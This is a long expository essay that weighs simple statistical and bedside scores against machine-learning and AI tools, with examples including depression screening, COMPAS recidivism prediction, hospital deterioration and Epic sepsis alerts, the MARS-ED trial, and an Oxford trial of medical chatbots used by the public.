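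One cause was how the models handled censoring, which here means that people left their practice before the ten years were up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack within ten years, at an even rate, and half of all patients move away after five years. The records will miss 25 of the heart attacks. A model that counts everyone who left as healthy will estimate a risk of 7.5 percent instead of 10. Ordinary logistic regression is as prone to this mistake as a neural network. Survival models, an older family of statistical methods, avoid it by counting each person only for the time they are in the records. Here a survival model did better than both a more complex model and logistic regression, which is equally simple.

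### Reweighting a depression questionnaire

Doctors usually score a depression questionnaire by adding up the answers and comparing the total with a cut-off. In *Optimizing the predictive power of depression screenings using machine learning*, Terhorst, Sander and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could predict a diagnosis more accurately from the same answers. They used 1,030 assessments from two German trials, each with a diagnosis from a structured interview, and tried 261 combinations of model and data preparation for each of three depression scales.

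| Scale | Who fills it in | AUC of the total | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIDS-16 | Clinician | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| HAM-D-17 | Clinician | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 0.818 | 0.832 |

The gain on QIDS-16 was clear, and the best model was a logistic regression on the scale's own items. Adding age, gender and summary statistics of the answers raised its AUC by only another 0.002, to 0.937, so almost all of the improvement came from weighting some symptoms more than others. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that fitted weights begin to beat equal ones at 15 or 20 observations per item, since the training set contained nearly 50 assessments per item.

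A clinic could get part of the practical gain without a model, by adjusting the QIDS-16 cut-off to suit its patients. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.79 with the usual cut-off, 0.82 with the adjusted one, and 0.87 with the regression.

The gain may also be smaller elsewhere. Many of the two trials' 505 participants contributed several assessments, which the researchers split at random, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The psychologists who conducted the diagnostic interviews also completed the QIDS-16, which probably makes the scale look better than it would in a busy surgery. The gain on the PHQ-9, which patients can complete in the waiting room, was 0.014.

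### Predicting new arrests

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how well it predicted who would be arrested again within two years, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right 65.4 percent of the time.

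Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression using two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They trained it on 80 percent of the defendants, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. It was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for a more flexible model using seven facts. Always predicting no new arrest would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

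They also paid 400 people online to judge defendants from a short description. Each person judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was correct. On a sample of 1,000 defendants, the majority vote of 20 people was right 67.0 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2 percent of the time. Chance could explain the difference.

Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that the risk score uses only six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had mentioned, and that the results confirmed its accuracy. If the score is a formula with six inputs, the study compared two simple methods. It then shows that a court gained no accuracy by buying the product, but not that sophisticated AI fails at this task.

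Zhiyuan Lin and three colleagues challenged the finding about human predictions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They reproduced the original result but showed that people did much worse without immediate feedback, which judges rarely get. In one test on violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time and people about 60 percent, because people predicted violence too often. But only about 11 percent of the defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, so by this measure COMPAS did no better than always predicting "no". These results also don't show that COMPAS outperforms the two-variable model.

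Matias Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the rate of new arrests from about 36 to 45 percent. At the correct rate, always predicting no new arrest would be right about 64 percent of the time, so the published accuracy figures overstate how much each method improved on guessing.

The two-variable model also had an advantage over COMPAS because Dressel and Farid trained it on defendants from the same county as those it was tested on. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether the COMPAS formula is well designed, but such a model is still a realistic alternative for a county that holds its own records.

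### Predicting how children's lives turn out

COMPAS may have used too little information. The Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, which a long-running American study had collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer entered job training.

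The 160 teams that took part received the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept three-eighths for the final test and scored each entry with

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − training average)².

Predicting the training average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The baseline was a regression on four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

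The best entries scored about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.23 is modest, since the typical error was about 12 percent smaller than the trivial predictor's. The winners were only slightly better than the four-variable regression, even though the organisers picked the best of 160 entries for each outcome, which favours the complex models. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

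It is fair to object that 2,121 training families are too few to find patterns among nearly 13,000 variables, and the result cannot rule out better predictions from much larger datasets. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and other members of the group interviewed 40 of the families to look for further reasons why prediction was poor. They concluded that some of the causes were events after the data were collected, some were things the survey never measured, and some were patterns that a limited sample cannot reveal. A better algorithm helps only with the third kind.

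### Hospital records against a questionnaire

The questionnaire is sometimes the weaker method. American hospitals increasingly ask patients about housing, food, transport, money and legal problems so that staff can refer them for help. In *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models in identifying patients*, Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues (2024) put these questions to 1,101 adults in an Indianapolis emergency department, then tried to predict which of them would need social services within 30 days.

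A boosted decision tree model using the five yes-or-no answers had an AUC of 0.580. The same type of model had an AUC of 0.765 when it used over 100 facts from the previous year's medical, billing and address records. Adding age and gender to both models raised their AUCs to 0.640 and 0.772. The record-based model also requires no work from patients or staff, so it could cover people who never fill in a form.

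The answers were poor predictors because so many patients reported problems. About 63 percent of patients who later needed services lacked secure access to food, as did 63 percent of those who didn't need services, so even honest answers to that question could not distinguish the two groups.

The comparison nevertheless favoured the records, because the researchers could not observe need directly and instead counted referrals, appointments, orders and notes in the hospital's own files. A patient who visits often has more chances to receive a referral, and the model had data on how often patients visited. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) warns more generally that a model may learn what clinicians are likely to do next and offer them no new insight. A questionnaire may still be better at finding hungry patients whom nobody has referred.

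Mazurenko and colleagues judged that the record-based model fell short of being clinically useful. It identified 70 percent of the white patients who needed services but only 36 percent of the Hispanic patients. The researchers did not test the records and the questionnaire together, so it is unknown how much the records add to the questionnaire. They also did not try a logistic regression on the records, so the gain can be attributed to the richer data but not necessarily to the boosted trees.

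### Ten patients and a language model

Regression performs poorly when it has very few records to learn from. For a rare disease, a hospital may have complete records for only a few dozen patients. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested whether a language model's general medical knowledge could make up for the shortage of records.

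The researchers used three datasets: deaths within 30 days among sepsis patients, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. For each, they drew nine training sets of 10, 20 or 50 patients and always tested on 400 others. They put the training patients' details and outcomes in the prompt and asked GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B to classify a new patient. All three datasets came out after the models' stated knowledge cut-offs of October and December 2023, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

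With ten training patients, the language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94 and significantly beat all five conventional methods, including logistic regression and TabPFN. With 20, they were still significantly ahead on sepsis and stomach cancer. The conventional methods needed about 50 patients to match the language models' results with ten. The language models' performance also depended less on which patients were in the training set.

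Bigan and Dufour looked for the source of the language models' advantage by removing the medical context. They replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes, rescaled the numbers and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models then did no better than the conventional methods, so their advantage had come from prior information about what the measurements mean.

This is a real gain at a low price, under 1.4 US cents per prediction in the paper's worked example. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are now old, and stronger models may do better. However, the two models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and needed recalibration before they could be used as risk estimates. Bigan and Dufour also hold shares in a company that develops predictive models.

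The more important gap is the choice of baselines, all of which began with no medical knowledge. Doctors with ten patients would normally use a published clinical score, or ask a specialist which three measurements matter and add them up, rather than fit a new regression. The study did not test these alternatives, which also use prior knowledge.

### When complexity pays

Complex models have their clearest advantage when the data are not already in a table. A single pixel of an X-ray is uninformative on its own, and nobody can list in advance the combinations of pixels that reveal a tumour. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is superior for images and text. Text can also improve a simple model, because a regression can use clinicians' notes once software has turned them into columns. In the Indianapolis study, software searched these notes for signs of social problems, and a mention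 of legal trouble was among the five most useful facts.

Machine learning also shows promise on long sequences of events, because their order and timing carry information that a table of totals omits. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a Transformer on Danish records of jobs, income and health covering about six million people. The model predicted deaths over the next four years among people aged 35 to 65 more accurately than life tables, logistic regression or simpler neural networks.

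A very large sample helps a model learn such patterns only if they exist in the data. In the British heart study, machine learning did no better than the older methods despite having 3.6 million patients, because each patient still contributed only a short list of familiar risk factors. With only a few dozen patients or a handful of events, a pretrained model can outperform the older methods by using knowledge that the sample lacks.

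Hospitals can sometimes combine machine learning with statistical models instead of choosing one. Neuroscience News' *Integrating Machine Learning Boosts Disease Prediction Accuracy* summarises a review in which such combinations generally predicted disease more accurately than either method alone. The gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify maintaining two systems.

Most medical and social tables lie between these extremes, with hundreds or thousands of people and a few dozen columns. An analyst with such a table should fit a careful regression first and then consider what information is missing. For the women in Wu and Wang's study, recording the clinician's judgement raised AUC at least ten times as much as switching from regression to the best of the other models did.

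## Hospital warning systems against bedside scores

A patient on a hospital ward can become dangerously ill within hours, often between doctor's visits. Warning systems combine the patient's latest measurements into a risk score and alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. A deterioration alert means the patient may soon die or need intensive care. A sepsis alert means the patient may have, or soon develop, sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4 percent increase in deaths.

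Nurses worked out bedside scores on paper long before hospitals had electronic records. Companies now sell AI systems that do the same job with far more data, and a hospital can compare the two on the same patients.

### What the bedside scores count

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed in Britain, covers breathing rate, blood oxygen, use of extra oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness. Each adds up to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, for a maximum of 20. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and 7 triggers an emergency one.

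Doctors commonly use two other scores when they suspect an infection. SIRS is positive when a patient has at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white blood cell count. qSOFA is positive when a patient has at least two of three signs: 22 or more breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and confusion.

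These scores can give different results for the same patient. For example, a hypothetical patient might be alert, with a temperature of 38.4°C, a pulse of 105, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute and a blood oxygen level of 95 percent without extra oxygen. This patient scores 6 points on NEWS, enough for an urgent review. SIRS is also positive, with at least three signs present, but qSOFA is negative because only the breathing rate meets one of its criteria.

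NEWS usually performs better than qSOFA and SIRS. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* examined 1.5 million stays at 28 American hospitals and found that NEWS ranked patients by their risk of death better than the other two scores, even among those with a suspected infection. A company that compares its sepsis tool only with SIRS has therefore chosen a weak baseline. But NEWS still misses many patients. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, a review of studies of patients with infections, warns that the score's low sensitivity could delay lifesaving treatment.

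### Trading missed cases for false alarms

Lowering an alert threshold catches more patients who are about to deteriorate but also causes more false alarms. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) report both effects for 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Patients deteriorated in 16,693 of those stays, meaning that they died on an ordinary ward or went straight from there to intensive care.

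| NEWS threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Deteriorations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 2,638 | 101,246 |
| 7 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 5,455 | 40,253 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 misses 2,817 more deteriorations and avoids 60,993 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra miss. The higher threshold is better only if one missed deterioration does less harm than 22 unnecessary alerts. The harm from unnecessary alerts includes the time nurses lose with other patients and the risk that staff begin to ignore alerts.

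Comparing two tools at thresholds chosen separately can be misleading because the results depend so much on the threshold. Edelson and colleagues set a moderate threshold at which each tool had about the same sensitivity as NEWS at 5 points, and a high threshold at which each had about the same specificity as NEWS at 7.

### Six scores on the same patients

The comparison included three scores that a nurse can calculate by hand: NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The three commercial AI scores were eCART, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index from Epic Systems, whose record software covered 48 percent of American acute-care hospital beds in 2022. The middle columns of the table show how often the patient deteriorated within 24 hours of a high score.

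| Score | AUC | Correct alarms, moderate threshold | Correct alarms, high threshold | Deteriorations caught, high threshold | Median warning, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 76% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 65% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 67% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 47% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 54% | 1 hour |
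| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 65% | 5 hours |

NEWS had a higher AUC than Epic's index at all seven hospitals. NEWS and the Rothman Index had almost identical AUCs, with the Rothman Index slightly ahead at three hospitals, but a larger share of NEWS's alarms were correct at both thresholds.

The warning times exaggerate the difference between the tools because Edelson and colleagues counted a deterioration with no alert as zero hours' warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations at its high threshold, so its median warning time was zero, however early its successful alerts came. At the moderate threshold, Epic's index caught about as many deteriorations as NEWS, and both had a median of 31 hours.

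eCART clearly did better than all the others. At the moderate threshold it caught only 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS and set off alerts in 41,540 fewer stays, although its median warning was 22 hours instead of 31. At the high threshold it caught 1,473 more deteriorations with 4,809 fewer alerts. Edelson and colleagues credit its boosted decision trees and its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores use.

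The researchers have a commercial interest in that result. Their affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, and two of them, Matthew Churpek and Kyle Carey, helped develop eCART. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, whereas staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time. If a nurse acts on a warning and prevents a deterioration, a correct alarm looks like a false one. This could have made Epic and Rothman look worse, but the ranking was similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes that explanation less likely. AgileMD has little to gain from showing that a free score performs well, so the good result for NEWS is easier to trust than the size of eCART's lead.

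Other studies of Epic's index have had mixed results. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier ones, and the index appeared to beat NEWS in two of them, from Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt study counted emergency team calls as deteriorations, and staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen Epic's score.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of the index, including the one from Yale, and found an average AUC of 0.79, close to the average of 0.80 in Epic's own figures. At Yale, however, a bedside score that nurses can calculate by hand performed slightly better than the index.

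A complex model may be worth running on only some patients. In the Danish study of two million admissions, machine learning had a slightly higher net benefit than NEWS across all patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) gives the results by risk group. Among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, the model correctly identified at most 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. Among those with 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000, or about one per 128 patients. This is partly because deaths are much more common in the second group, so there are more to identify. A hospital could score everyone with NEWS and run the model only on those who score 7 or more.

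### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with fixed weights, though it had a reputation as an AI tool. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports that the model set off an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12 percent of those patients developed sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. According to Patel and colleagues, the model's sensitivity at that alert threshold was 33 percent, meaning it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

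The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly at other hospitals. A later study of nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are also the hospitals that most need a good warning. Patel and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites, with a 95 percent interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That whole interval is below the range Epic had reported.

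Those figures show that the model was less accurate than advertised, but not whether a simple score would have been better. In 2023, Schertz and colleagues compared Epic's model with SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA, a longer score that uses blood tests and other measurements to rate how well the organs are working. They used adult admissions to five hospitals in one health system. The trade publication TechTarget reported that Epic's model was more accurate than the three scores at higher thresholds but gave later warnings and missed more cases.

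Epic replied that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is a fair objection to the finding about timing. But lowering any score's threshold gives both earlier alerts and more false alarms, so earlier alerts alone wouldn't show that the model beats SIRS. Researchers would need to compare how early the model and SIRS give alerts when both raise the same number of alarms.

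### How a model can learn from doctors' orders

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis had little clinical value.

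The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can cause leakage, where the data used to make a prediction contain information about the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's score and triggers an alert at 10:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. An evaluation that treats 13:00 as the onset of sepsis will count the alert as a correct warning nearly three hours early, although the doctor was already treating the patient when it went off.

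Leakage of this kind can produce a high AUC. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 80 of those 100 before they meet the sepsis criteria, and for 90 of the other 900. A model that uses only whether an order exists has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so its AUC is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. If evaluators use only data from before the first order, the model gives every patient the same score and its AUC falls to 0.5.

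The Michigan researchers calculated the 0.63 without scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In other outside tests, the first version's AUC fell as low as 0.47, worse than guessing, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

A bedside score is less exposed to this problem because it relies mainly on measurements of the patient's body rather than on the doctor's decisions. Staff decisions still affect it somewhat. NEWS adds 2 points when staff give a patient extra oxygen, and a worried nurse may measure a patient more often.

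### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model made of boosted decision trees, which each health system can retrain on its own records. When the meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson said that most of its studies had tested first-generation models and that outside researchers had since validated the new one, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

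*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. Its results support much of what Epic said. The new model performed better than the old one at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model.

The new model also lost much less accuracy when leakage was reduced. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, all common signs that a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another. Some leakage may remain, because the model still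 uses medication, procedures and nursing assessments, which can reflect a suspicion of sepsis before any of the three orders.

False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old model. These figures count each patient once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2 to 4 percent of high scores, and the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86 instead of 0.82 to 0.92. The per-patient figures are more relevant to a hospital that keeps a watchlist, and the per-score figures to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

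The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of all sepsis patients caught. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These were 30 percent of all sepsis patients at Michigan. Catching 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent means catching about 42 percent of the total.

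Live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. The study defined a suspected infection as a culture plus antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help make the model's prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small. The same definition leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who are the patients an alert could help most.

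The main gap is the baseline. Epic's old model was weak, so beating it does not show that the new model beats a nurse's score. Wong and colleagues write that the new model outperforms SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA, but they rely on studies of other patients. They did not run NEWS or any other bedside score on their own 227,091 cases, although most of the measurements needed would have been in the same records.

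By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Organisations using the old model have good evidence for upgrading but much less evidence about whether they need either model.

### Comparing alerts before and after a switch

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's alert in two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues list it among the studies in which the alert's first version performed poorly. A hospital that replaces a simple rule-based alert with Epic's could also compare patient outcomes before and after the switch.

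A before-and-after comparison of two alerts is closer to the choice a hospital faces than an AUC is, because it tests both alerts in actual use. But the design is weak because patients, staff and treatments also change over time, and the study cannot separate those changes from the effect of the alert. Suppose better treatment lowered the death rate among sepsis patients by one percentage point between the two periods. If the later alert caused one more death per 100 sepsis patients than the earlier one, the study would find no difference.

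Including more patients reduces the role of chance but not the influence of whatever else changed at the hospital. The number of informative patients is also far smaller than the total. If sepsis were as common as in the four health systems, only about 3,300 of 100,000 emergency patients would have it.

A stronger study would switch many hospitals from one alert to the other at different times, in random order, so that researchers could use the hospitals yet to switch to measure changes unrelated to the switch.

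A hospital that already has a working rule should want such evidence before it switches. Edelson and colleagues note that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms, so the software may be a smaller expense than the staff time and training needed to replace an alert.

### Tools that beat the simple scores

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI test that the US regulator has authorised, did much better than bedside scores in a direct comparison. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson and Updike, 2026) reports results for 6,027 adults with a suspected infection at seven American hospital sites.

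| Method | AUC for sepsis | AUC for death in hospital | AUC for intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| SOFA | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Procalcitonin (blood test) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| NEWS | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SIRS | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All the differences from the ImmunoScore were statistically significant, but their size varied considerably with the choice of baseline. For sepsis, the gain was 0.23 over SIRS and 0.10 over SOFA. For intensive care, it was only 0.04 over NEWS.

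The ImmunoScore combines vital signs with blood tests, while each alternative in the table is a single score or a single test, so part of its advantage could come from using more information. Comparing it with a logistic regression on the same inputs would show how much the AI model adds. Even so, a hospital that relies on NEWS or SIRS alone would get clearly better predictions from the ImmunoScore.

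Good performance can also carry over to new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, another machine learning model, at four sites in a community health system. Its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, varying far less than the AUC of Epic's first model did across the nine hospitals.

### Better predictions, same treatment

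Even a tool that clearly outperforms the bedside scores may not change what doctors do. The MARS-ED trial tested this at an emergency department in Maastricht, the Netherlands. Its machine learning score, RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. The trial randomly assigned 1,303 adults to standard care, with or without their doctor seeing the score.

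According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84. NEWS and two longer clinical scores had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75, and the doctors' intuition, measured with three short questions, scored between 0.73 and 0.76. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* reports higher AUCs for RISKINDEX, between 0.88 and 0.98, in earlier tests at three other hospitals.

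Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect on deaths, and its results are compatible with anything from 2.6 fewer to 2.9 more deaths per 100 patients. But a score that doctors merely read can save lives only by changing their decisions, and the estimate of how often that happened is much more precise. One change in 644 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 0.9 percent.

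One likely reason is that doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. In 47 percent of cases the score matched their expectations, which gave them no reason to reconsider. In another 27 percent it was higher than they expected, but they still almost never changed the plan. A high risk of death within a month does not indicate which treatment would lower it, so a doctor may believe the score and have no use for it. Showing the score earlier might have had more effect. The results also come from a single emergency department and may not hold in others.

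Alerts linked to a specific action have more encouraging results. Edelson and colleagues cite studies in which deaths among high-risk patients fell after hospitals introduced an earlier version of eCART or a similar system at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. With eCART, patients also went to intensive care sooner and staff rechecked vital signs more often. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that calls the hospital's rapid response team without waiting for a nurse or doctor to decide. The team came more often and fewer patients died.

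That study found an association, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. It also doesn't show how much of any benefit came from AI. The benefit may come more from the automatic call than from the model, and a computer can just as easily call the team when a patient's NEWS reaches 7. A trial could measure what the model adds by having NEWS trigger the call on some wards and the AI model on others, with thresholds set so that both call the team equally often.

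## Chatbots against web search and people's own judgement

The doctors in the MARS-ED trial received a finished risk score and only had to decide whether to act on it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to mention the symptoms that matter, understand the reply and pick the right suggestion from it. A medical exam tests none of these steps, because the question already contains the relevant facts and the model's answer goes straight to the marker.

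What users gain from a chatbot is its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had:

uplift = (score of people using the AI system) − (score of people using their usual resources).

This formula does not include the model's own score. Researchers measure uplift with a randomised trial, as in MARS-ED, and the control group's instructions set the baseline. If the control group may not look anything up, a chatbot can seem valuable just for supplying facts that a search engine would also have found. Telling them to use whatever they would normally use at home is more realistic. The baseline is then higher in countries with a good public health website.

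In another design, both groups can use the internet but only one can also use AI models, which isolates what the models add to a web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this design to test beginners on laboratory tasks.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with people's usual sources. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions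 that could explain each case.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or the control group. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. An answer counted as correct if it named one condition from the doctors' list. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

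Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group did significantly better than the users of any of the chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users were right, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.88 and its success rate was about 47 percent. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the rate as "more than 40 percent". Using the 47 percent estimate, the models alone beat the control group by almost 50 percentage points, but people using them did about 14 points worse than the control group.

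Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the chatbots made no clear difference to that choice. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time. Across all four groups, people were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about six percentage points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

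Bean and colleagues conclude in their online summary that people are "better off not using chatbots". That is a reasonable reading of the results on naming conditions, but it overstates the results on decisions about care, where chatbot users did about as well as other participants.

The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to read about invented cases of illness. A frightened patient might try harder or think less clearly. This affects both groups, so it casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison. The choice of common illnesses may have mattered more, because people can often recognise a cold or hay fever without help. Bean and colleagues accept that the results might differ for rare conditions.

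### Where the conversations failed

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost at each stage.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one to the user | User named one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

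The first loss occurred because the models often lacked the facts they needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users gave only part of the relevant information in their first message, and seven of those 16 added symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people described the same case of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one said the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o told them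 that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. Even assuming every correct answer came from the chatbot, users kept a correct suggestion only about half the time they received one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they chose little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

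Professionals can have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians and also found that clinicians working with AI did not always beat the AI alone.

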